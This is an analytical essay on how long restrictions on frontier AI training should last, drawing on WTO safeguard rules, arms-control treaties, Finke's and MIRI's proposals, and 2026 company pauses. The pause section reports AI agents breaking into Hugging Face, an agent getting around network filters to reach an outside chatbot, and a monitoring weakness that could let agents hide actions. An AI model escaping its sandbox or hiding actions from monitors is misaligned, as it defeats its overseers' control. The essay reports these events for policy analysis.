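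Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. It applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it, and the US doesn't. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* lists seven investigations opened in the first half of 2026 by five MPIA members: Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the Philippines. The EU and the Philippines opened four more in the autumn, bringing the total for the five to 11 of the year's 26 known cases.

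The other 15 include all those from Madagascar, Türkiye, South Africa, Russia and India. If one of these governments loses a case, it can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, unless it has agreed to some other form of appeal.

The post suggests that MPIA arbitrators might reconsider the conditions for safeguards, since they have already reconsidered how strictly to review anti-dumping decisions. If they relaxed the unforeseen developments test, for example, the new safeguards would be harder to challenge.

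Slow rulings would remain a problem. Türkiye complained about the EU's steel safeguard 20 months after it began, and the panel reported 25 months later. If the EU imposed a four-year safeguard on hybrid vehicles in July 2027 and a dispute followed the same timetable, the panel would report in April 2031, three months before the first term ended. Any arbitration would come after that.

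## How long proposed restrictions on frontier AI training would last

The main proposals for restricting frontier AI training differ on when the restriction should end. One would end it after five years, or seven at most, unless governments had agreed by then on conditions for easing it. Another would keep it indefinitely. AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, but only for days or weeks.

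Frontier training means training AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Both proposals rely on a compute limit, a cap on the number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train one model. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people.

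### How earlier treaties end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how eight arms-control and environmental treaties could end. None sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit provisions mostly cover one country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

| Treaty | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
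| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | Made permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | No withdrawals |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date; members may leave after four years | No withdrawals |
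| START, on US and Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Later treaties replaced it; the last, New START, has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date; members may leave after three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | No withdrawals |

Only three of the eight began with a fixed term, and their histories don't point in one direction. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty liked it enough to make it permanent, while Japan left the naval treaty as soon as its terms allowed. (Finke's reference to a 24-year period for the naval treaty is evidently a slip for 14.)

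The naval treaty is probably the closest parallel to a compute limit. It set numerical limits on future ships, such as maximum displacement and gun diameter. Finke calls it a relative success, though he notes that several members broke it, some only in spirit and some outright.

### Four tests for an ending

Finke judged seven conditions for easing or ending a compute limit against four tests, listed here from most to least weight. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition shows whether the danger has passed, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. The second is preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves governments to change their minds. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, or whether earlier treaties used the condition successfully.

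| Way to ease or end the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
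| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

In one researcher's qualitative judgment, a fixed time limit does well on verifiability because anyone can check whether the date has passed, but it scores low on accuracy because the limit expires whether or not AI has become safer to develop.

Finke also warns that, as the end date approached, developers who were confident that governments wouldn't renew the agreement could prepare for a burst of development afterwards. For example, a company could buy chips and finish a data centre in the last year of the limit, then start training on the first day after it. The limit would then delay dangerous training without making it less dangerous, and the jump at the end could be larger than if there had been no limit. Governments might have to extend the restrictions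 to these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A known end date would also help companies concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

The warning depends on whether developers expect the restrictions to be renewed. A company that thought renewal likely would be reluctant to pay for a data centre that might stand idle. The safeguard record suggests that companies and governments do plan around an expiry date, since the EU had a stricter steel regime ready for the day after its safeguard ended.

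Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only option that Finke rates high on accuracy. But he doesn't recommend a specific condition, and his examples show why choosing one is hard. In one experiment on preventing misuse, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours or so trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers then opened the challenge to the public, several people took less than five days to find methods that worked on all ten. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its members would have concluded too early that the problem was solved.

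A period without AI accidents is also weak evidence that the limit can be eased, according to Finke, because AI development that is safe under the restrictions may not be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

### Five years, and perhaps two more

Finke recommends that governments agree to a five-year limit on frontier AI training and, during that time, set up an organization to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

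The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order, so he would impose the restriction at once and work out the conditions for lifting it later.

This design gives governments that want to resume training a reason to reject every proposal. If the signatories accept a set of conditions, the limit stays until someone meets them, but if they can't agree on conditions or an extension, it ends when its term expires. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. That would help only if the group left out the governments most eager to resume, which would probably be the ones with the leading AI companies.

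Any signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months. With four months' notice, a signatory could leave before the outsider caught up. That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

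Even if a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a country leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a realistic chance that a non-signatory will overtake the signatories might qualify as such a change.

A compute limit also weakens while it is in force, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full report on MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the same limit would allow a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. After seven years the factor would be 2,187. Progress would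 probably be slower under a limit, since researchers couldn't test new methods on the largest models, but a limit fixed for five years would still be much looser by the end. Finke accepts this and says his limit would not pause AI development.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Its Article XV, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets a country withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During those months, the country must give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to destroy humanity. MIRI's withdrawal clause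 is meant to prevent a country from resuming training, which Finke's would allow.

The draft is also much stricter in scope. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used, and requires developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. It also restricts research that would let developers get around the limit by improving their methods.

The rules for approving individual training runs differ between two published versions. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a run is approved if an international authority doesn't respond to a report within 30 days. The authority can extend this deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A developer's government can appeal to the authority's director or governing council against excessive delay, but the article doesn't define "excessive". The report by Scher and colleagues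 drops the 30-day rule. No run in this range may start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, so either country's inspectors can hold up a run indefinitely.

Both versions also let the authority halt a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. The halt lasts until the authority judges it safe to continue. The authority has no deadline for that judgment and does not have to justify the halt again after a set period.

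One restriction in the report does expire automatically. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the computing thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. This resembles the WTO's time limit on provisional safeguards, which is 200 days.

The council in MIRI's plan would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could keep the main ban in place by refusing to relax it. A review conference would meet every three years, but the ban would stay unchanged if the conference failed to agree. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, disagreement would end the limit.

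Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under certain conditions, including a field of AI safety research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and expect that the halt could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve.

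That is a good reason not to promise an end after five years. It is a weaker reason for having no date at which governments must justify the restriction again, since a halt could still last a long time if governments renewed it at each review. MIRI would presumably answer that letting the restriction expire by mistake is much worse than keeping it a year too long. That follows if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks. Governments that think the risk is lower, or the benefits of AI greater, have less reason to accept a treaty that another member can keep in force against their wishes.

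### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training several times in 2026 after security failures. In July, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at a task. It described the pause in the past tense, so the public learned its length only after it ended.

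A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more tests in which attackers try to break through its defences.

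| What OpenAI paused | Announced end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | None while it ran, as far as is known; later described as two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | When there was more evidence that the model behaved as intended; no date | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and tool use for its most capable models, from 20 September | When it had closed the gap and done more security tests; no date | Resumed on 1 October |
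| The model that got around the network filters | Never | OpenAI said it would not resume training it |

The conditions seem to have been useful in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the tests found previously unknown flaws that let agents escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. A pause with a fixed length and no conditions might have ended before anyone found them.

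But the conditions were weak in other ways. The second required OpenAI to perform tests but did not define a passing result. OpenAI itself decided, after eleven days, that it had met both conditions. It did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards in actual use, but the two groups said they hadn't verified this, so outsiders were still relying on the company's word. These weaknesses were separate from the September gap, so the report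 doesn't show that OpenAI resumed too early.

OpenAI had set itself a much shorter deadline in August. When its monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the September incident, the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered that run, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

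OpenAI has also promised in general terms to slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard. This gives a reason to start a pause but leaves the company to decide when its safeguards have become adequate.

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was narrower than a pause on the models themselves, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. The length of that pause doesn't provide a rule for when a similar one should end.

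Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing development to gain "an extra year or two". That goal doesn't set an expiry date, because nobody could say exactly when the industry had gained the time. It would depend on how soon the same models would have appeared without the slowdown. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a calendar date in advance, but they would then face Finke's problem of developers preparing for that date.

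### Trade law and training limits

No published proposal for restricting AI training appears to be modeled on the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards. Finke drew on arms control and environmental treaties, and MIRI's precedents come mostly from arms control. A footnote to MIRI's withdrawal article mentions the GATT, but only as an example of a treaty without an end date that governments later replaced.

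Governments couldn't use the Agreement on Safeguards itself to limit training, because it covers imported goods, and a limit on what a country's own developers may train restricts no imports. A safeguard also requires an injured domestic industry, whereas a training limit would protect the public from a danger that the domestic industry might be creating.

Access to a foreign AI model is probably a service in most cases, such as when a company pays to use a model running on servers abroad. Trade in services falls under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Article X of that treaty required members to negotiate rules on emergency safeguards for services, to take effect within three years of the WTO's start in 1995, but members never agreed on any. A government that blocked foreign models trained above its limit would therefore have no safeguard rules to rely on,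 and no four-year term or eight-year ceiling would apply. If it had promised to keep its market open, it would have to defend the ban under the treaty's exceptions for matters such as public order, health or security, which have no fixed time limits.

AI chips are goods, so a country could in principle impose a safeguard on imported chips. It would first have to find that the imports were seriously injuring its own chipmakers. The resulting tariff might make training more expensive, but it would have to end when the chipmakers no longer needed help, regardless of how dangerous AI had become. The safeguard rules don't cover controls on chip exports.

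Governments could copy the design of the WTO's time limits without its permission, by writing a first term, a maximum duration or a waiting period into an AI treaty or a national law. They would also have to decide who enforced those limits, because WTO panels hear only disputes under the WTO's own agreements.

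## Which safeguard limits would work for AI training

A rule that ends a measure unless someone justifies it again carries different risks for trade and for AI training. When a safeguard on bicycles expires, the tariff returns to the lower level that the country promised its trading partners, which WTO members agreed long ago was better. But developers may resume training that governments thought dangerous once a limit on it expires. India's finance ministry was late to act in 2025, and importers brought in flat steel without a safeguard duty for 53 days. If an AI regulator were 53 days late, a company could start a large training run in that time, and the finished model would still exist after the regulator renewed the limit.

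A training limit would be a promise between governments, like a maximum tariff, which has no end date. A safeguard temporarily releases one country from such a promise, so its closest counterpart in an AI treaty would be permission for one country to exceed the training limit for a while.

Most of the judgments in this section are inferences from the trade cases and from research on treaties, and no government has tested them.

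### A temporary exemption from a compute limit

Helfer distinguishes exit, in which a country leaves a treaty, from escape, in which it temporarily suspends some obligations but stays a member. Finke's plan and MIRI's draft treaty both let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, but neither appears to offer a temporary exemption.

Suppose twenty countries agree not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to pass that limit. Under Finke's plan, a worried member could withdraw on four months' notice, and others would probably follow. With an exemption clause, that member could instead stay in the treaty and train one larger model, perhaps to defend its computer networks. Unless its government took further action, the exemption would then lapse and the limit would apply again, just as a tariff returns to its promised level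 after a safeguard ends.

An exemption clause might also make a long treaty easier to accept. Helfer cites a 1981 argument by Bilder that a treaty with a limited duration or easy withdrawal needs fewer other ways of managing risk. Conversely, a treaty that manages risk in other ways should have less need for a short term or easy withdrawal, so governments might accept a longer-lasting compute limit if they could count on a workable exemption.

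Rosendorff and Milner note, however, that the SALT agreements on US and Soviet nuclear missiles had no escape clause. A likely reason is that missiles built during an exemption would remain afterwards. A tariff stops raising prices when it ends, but a developer can copy a model trained during an exemption and use it for years. An exemption from AI training limits would therefore need a cap on the number and size of training runs as well as an end date.

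Other members would also have to check the case for an exemption before training began. A government can impose a safeguard without other members' approval, and exporters can challenge it only later. In the four most recent disputes, exporters waited almost 44 months on average for a panel's ruling, far longer than a training run normally takes. Prior approval would solve that problem, but it would let a rival delay an exemption that a country urgently needed.

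Helfer describes a more basic objection, that escape clauses let states depart from a treaty just when compliance matters most. For a treaty on AI training, a race against a country outside it would be one of those times.

### Starting a halt before the evidence is complete

A version of the 200-day limit would let a regulator with only preliminary evidence halt training, then require it to publish a full finding by the deadline or lift the halt. Canada's steel case shows that this can work, since a tribunal rejected five of the seven provisional surtaxes within the deadline. MIRI's draft treaty sets no such deadline.

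The main difficulty is getting evidence from the developer. In a safeguard case, the domestic industry has most of the evidence and answers the questionnaires because it wants the measure. An AI developer has most of the evidence about its own model but usually wants the halt to end, so it could answer slowly and let the 200 days run out.

A regulator could pause the time limit on a halt while a developer withholds information. Under the WTO agreement, if a company claims confidentiality without good reason and refuses to release even a summary, investigators may disregard what it submitted. With a similar rule for AI, a developer that kept its safety tests secret without good reason couldn't use them to get the halt lifted.

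The refund is harder to copy. Canada could return its steel surtaxes because it was holding the money. A government that stops a training run holds nothing it could give back. The developer loses months of work, its idle chips lose value, and a rival may release a similar model first. The government could compensate the developer for the idle chips, but it could only guess what the unfinished model would have earned.

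Better training methods would make up for part of the delay. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer restricted for 200 days could then train the same model with about 45 percent fewer operations. But its rivals would benefit equally from better methods, and any that had kept training might already have an equivalent model.

A halt that covered every developer would do less of this damage, because no developer inside the treaty would fall behind another. The lack of a refund matters most when a regulator stops one company, so a single-company halt should probably have a much shorter deadline than 200 days.

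### Ending and extending a halt

The eight-year ceiling is the easiest safeguard limit to apply, and a maximum duration for training restrictions would be just as clear. But the expiry date would not depend on how dangerous the training was. The ceiling would end a restriction even when the evidence of danger was overwhelming, unless governments could reimpose it under another law, as the EU did with steel. In that case the ceiling would achieve little.

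Requiring fresh evidence to extend a restriction suits AI training better. The WTO's tests are whether the safeguard is still needed and whether the industry is adjusting. An AI regulator would instead have to find that the danger persists and that people are making progress in reducing it.

The first finding would be hard to make from experience alone. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos models governments that limit an agreement's duration so that they can renegotiate after learning how it distributes the gains. Random variation in the results makes this approach less useful, presumably because it makes it harder to tell how well the agreement is working. The problem is extreme for rare disasters. If unrestricted training carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would be a 92 percent chance of four years without one even with no restriction. A first term without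 a catastrophe would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the halt was needed. Regulators would need evidence from tests of the models themselves.

The requirement of progress would cause a worse problem if governments copied it directly. When an authority refuses to extend a safeguard because the industry hasn't adjusted, the industry loses protection through its own failure. If a regulator had to end a training halt because safety research had stalled, the public would be exposed to the danger, and developers who wanted to resume training would gain from the lack of progress. Whether the halt continues should depend only on the danger, while progress should determine whether governments may raise the limit. If research stalls, governments could respond in other ways, such as by giving it more public money.

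Governments would also have to define progress in advance, which the Agreement failed to do for adjustment. Finke discusses several ways to measure it. An expert council could estimate the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the restriction. It could instead judge solutions to a fixed list of safety problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. Signatories might also have to publish their plans for mass unemployment and other upheavals. Progress on the list of problems would probably be the easiest to judge, but solving them all might still leave a danger nobody had listed.

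### Loosening and mid-term review

Raising a compute limit in steps would avoid a sudden jump when it expires, and Finke's proposal also includes gradual increases. But more efficient training methods already loosen a fixed limit. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed limit would allow 81 times as much effective computing after four years. If governments also raised the limit by 20 percent a year, it would allow about 168 times as much.

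Just to keep the effective limit constant over those four years, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^24 operations to about 1.2 × 10^22, which the safeguard rules on loosening would prohibit. Governments that copied the loosening rule would have to judge each step by what developers can do under the limit. They could tell very little about that from a fixed percentage increase each year.

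A mid-term review could serve this purpose if it could tighten the limit as well as loosen it. But effective computing may grow ninefold in the two years before that review, so an annual review would be better.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a review can achieve without consequences. Its members meet every five years and must consider new scientific developments, but the results are often not binding, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms-control arrangements. Members are supposed to file documents on matters such as their biological defence research. In 2003 only 35 countries did so, and the highest total in any year up to 2022 was 98 submissions from about 185 members. Under a compute treaty, the limit could instead tighten automatically for a member that doesn't report.

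### Why a waiting period could be dangerous

A waiting period between halts would protect developers from repeated short interruptions, but it would also prevent a new halt in response to dangers that nobody knew about when the last one ended.

Suppose governments lift an eight-year halt because researchers have learned how to stop AI systems from escaping human control. Two years later, tests show that new models can help untrained people build biological weapons. If the AI rule copied the safeguard rule, governments would have to wait another six years before they could restrict training again. They could apply the waiting period only to new restrictions that address the same danger, but they would then argue about which dangers count as the same. The Commission treated more than twenty categories of steel as one product, and a regulator could similarly describe every danger from AI as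 one problem.

The waiting period could also lead an AI regulator to ignore an early warning so that it could still halt training if a worse one came. Bagwell and Staiger describe the same incentive in trade, where a government has reason to save a safeguard for a serious problem. It would be safer to limit repeated halts by requiring stronger evidence for a second one, or approval by a different body.

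### Who pays and who checks

A country that limited its own developers would face no retaliation from exporters, so it would need a law to make the limit more expensive over time. The government could pay developers for idle equipment and raise the payments each year, so the legislature would consider the halt with every budget. But the money would go to some of the world's richest companies, and the payments would rise whether or not the danger had fallen. A government short of money might end the halt just to save money.

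Requiring compensation makes more sense for an exemption, because the other members would bear part of the danger. But retaliation in kind would be a mistake, because if one country trained a model ten times over the limit and the others did the same, the limit would no longer have any effect. The exempted country could instead hand over chips, fund safety research or let the other members test the model.

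Outside review is probably the most valuable part of the safeguard system, since it found faults that the governments' own authorities had missed or ignored. But for AI, review would have to take weeks rather than years. The remedy would also need to change, because lifting a training halt over a badly written report would put the public at risk. The reviewer could give the regulator a short deadline to correct the decision, and lift the halt only if the regulator failed to do so.

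Outside review of exemptions would go further than arms control usually does. According to Helfer, arms-control treaties may require a government to explain its withdrawal, but they generally let it judge whether its own reasons qualify.

The table compares the two uses of the safeguard rules.

| Safeguard rule | A halt or limit on everyone's training | One country's exemption from the limit |
|---|---|---|
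| 200-day provisional period | Useful if the clock stops while developers withhold evidence | Too long, because a run could finish within it |
| Refund | No equivalent | Deletion of the model, if the country kept no copies |
| Eight-year ceiling | Poor fit | Useful, with months in place of years |
| Extension on need and progress | Need should decide; lack of progress shouldn't end the halt | Both tests fit |
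| Loosening in steps | Risky, because better methods already loosen the limit | The permitted excess could shrink in steps |
| Mid-term review | Useful if it can also tighten the limit | Useful |
| Waiting period | Could block a response to a new danger | Useful against repeated exemptions |
| Rising price | Nobody abroad to pay | Useful if the payment isn't permission to train |
| Outside review | Useful if it takes weeks | Necessary before training starts |

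Deleting the model would remedy a wrongly granted exemption better than anything could remedy a wrongly imposed halt. Deletion would still be an incomplete remedy, because the developer's staff would remember what they had learned.

### A halt that starts on 1 January 2027

Suppose governments stop all training above a set limit on 1 January 2027, on preliminary evidence, and apply the safeguard rules unchanged. The table compares the resulting deadlines with those in Finke's plan.

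| Date | Safeguard rules | Five-plus-two-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Provisional halt begins | Limit begins |
| 19 July 2027 | Day 200: the halt lapses without a full finding | No decision due |
| 31 December 2028 | Last day for the mid-term review | No decision due |
| 31 December 2030 | First term ends unless regulators justify an extension | Limit continues |
| 31 December 2031 | Extended halt continues | Governments agree on conditions for easing, extend the limit or let it end |
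| 31 December 2033 | Extended halt continues | Any extension ends |
| 31 December 2034 | Ceiling: the halt ends | Limit continues only if governments agreed on conditions that nobody has yet met |
| 1 January 2043 | First day on which governments may impose a new halt | No waiting period |

The maximum periods are similar, at eight years under the safeguard rules and seven under Finke's plan, but the safeguard rules would require far more justification early on. Regulators would need a full finding by July 2027. The case would have to be ready by about 19 June if they gave other governments as much notice as the EU gave before its definitive steel safeguard. They would then have to complete a review by the end of 2028 and make a new finding by the end of 2030. Finke's plan would require no formal decision for five years, although a new organization would be working on the conditions during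 that time.

After 2031 Finke's plan becomes more flexible, because agreed conditions could keep the limit in place, while the safeguard ceiling would end the halt on 31 December 2034 regardless. By then, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed limit would allow 6,561 times as much effective computing as at the start, so the ceiling might end a restriction that had already become much weaker.

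With the waiting period, developers would know that no new halt was possible for eight years, from 2035 to the end of 2042. This would worsen the problem Finke describes, of companies building data centres before the expiry date. Under Finke's plan, that investment would be riskier because governments could sign a new agreement the day after the old one ended.

### The case for an end date

Governments are more willing to sign agreements that they can later leave or renegotiate. Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that most agreements in a random sample of 234 international agreements from 1925 to 2004 had a finite duration. Governments often replaced a finite agreement with another one. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements were finite, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. Another of her papers, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*,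 finds that governments are more likely to choose a finite term when they are more averse to risk and more uncertain about the future, and the future of AI is unusually uncertain.

Rosendorff and Milner expected end dates and planned renegotiations to be more burdensome than escape clauses, and therefore less common. Koremenos's sample at least shows that end dates are common, although Rosendorff and Milner were writing mainly about trade agreements.

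The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, gave each exporting country a quota to stabilize prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, because the African countries knew they could bargain again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos argues that governments should judge reliability by how long cooperation lasts, and the series of coffee agreements lasted much longer than any one of them.

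A compute limit would create a similar conflict. Companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep selling them, while newcomers couldn't legally catch up. Those incumbents would have a reason to support the limit long after the danger had passed. If the limit had an end date, they would need the newcomers' consent to extend it, so newcomers and the governments behind them wouldn't have to persuade the incumbents to give up their advantage. This is the best argument for making every training restriction come up for renewal.

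End dates are also normal in agreements between adversaries. Brookings' *False flag* notes that the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons had a ten-year term. Good Authority's *Trump doesn’t like the Iran deal’s sunset provisions* (2018) says Iran refused any nuclear deal that would have permanently banned it from enriching uranium, because it didn't want to depend on Russian fuel indefinitely. Iran did accept limits on its centrifuges until 2025 and on its uranium stock until 2030.

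Koremenos's numbers show which durations governments choose, but they can't show that a finite agreement controls a danger better than an indefinite one. And the coffee agreements could end safely because the problem they addressed had largely gone away.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* finds that the longest-lasting of the six arrangements it studied relied on withdrawal clauses or end dates. But by 2023, the only one of the six still in force and working relatively well was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has a withdrawal clause and no end date. The study is therefore better evidence for letting countries leave a treaty than for ending it on a set date.

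### The case against an end date

If a restriction has a known end date, rivals can wait for it to expire. Rex Tillerson, then US secretary of state, complained in 2017 that one could almost "set the countdown clock" to the return of Iran's nuclear activities. Under the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about 12 months to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. After they expired, it could have installed enough centrifuges to do so in weeks. The United States left the deal in 2018, so it is unknown whether Iran would have waited.

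The model from Rosendorff and Milner can show why the last years are the weakest. Their countries trade indefinitely, so applying it to a deal with a fixed end is an adaptation. If the deal is worth P − N a year to a government, which weights each year by d relative to the one before, and n years remain after the current one, the future value of keeping the deal is

(P − N) × d × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

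If a deal is worth 1 a year to a government and the discount factor d is 0.9, the future value of a deal without an end date is 9. The future value of a deal with an end date is 4.7 when seven years remain, 1.7 when two remain, and zero in the final year. A government that could gain 2 by secretly training a larger model would therefore keep its promise at first and break it when two years remained. Its rivals could work this out, so they would have a reason to break the deal earlier.

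By the same calculation, a renewable term is better than a fixed ceiling. If governments see an even chance of renewing the deal for good, keeping it is still worth 4.5 in the final year, whereas a fixed ceiling leaves no chance of renewal.

Renewal also carries a risk, because a review that published how far each country's AI had advanced under the limit could help to end it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models deals that favour one side when neither knows at first which side that is. Each side stays while it is hopeful and leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the other is gaining more. Such deals can end too soon or last too long, and vagueness makes them last longer because the parties learn more slowly which side the deal favours.

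New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a maximum duration, much like a safeguard. Its term was ten years, and it could be extended by no more than five. The two governments used the extension in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the expiry, reports that the two countries had no informal arrangement and that a Russian foreign ministry source knew of no contacts on the subject.

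Russia had said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, told the newspaper that there was no sign the United States had exceeded them, but plenty of evidence that it was preparing to expand its arsenal. In October the Kremlin called for urgent talks, and President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Russia and China, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

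Expiry didn't lead to an immediate nuclear build-up, which is some comfort. But a country takes years to expand a nuclear arsenal, while a developer with a finished data centre could start training the day a limit expired.

Promises without an end date can become harder to break over time. In a 2024 paper for the Singapore research school RSIS, the arms-control specialist Simon Cleobury describes the voluntary halt to nuclear testing by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Any of them could end it at any time, but refraining from tests has become an international norm, so breaking the promise would now do a country much more political damage. Cleobury warns that a country could still secretly prepare to resume testing. Secret preparation for AI training would be easier if inspections ended when the limit expired.

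Governments could avoid that by giving different parts of a treaty different end dates. The limits in the Iran nuclear deal were set to expire between 2020 and 2041, and some were permanent, according to USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used the less safe order, with much of its inspection system ending ten years after the two sides had destroyed the missiles, while the ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from as early as 2008, and left the treaty in 2019. The violation might have happened even with continued inspections, since inspectors visited only selected sites. A compute treaty could make the training limit renewable and the reporting rules and chip inspections permanent, so that governments could still see who was preparing a large run if the limit lapsed.
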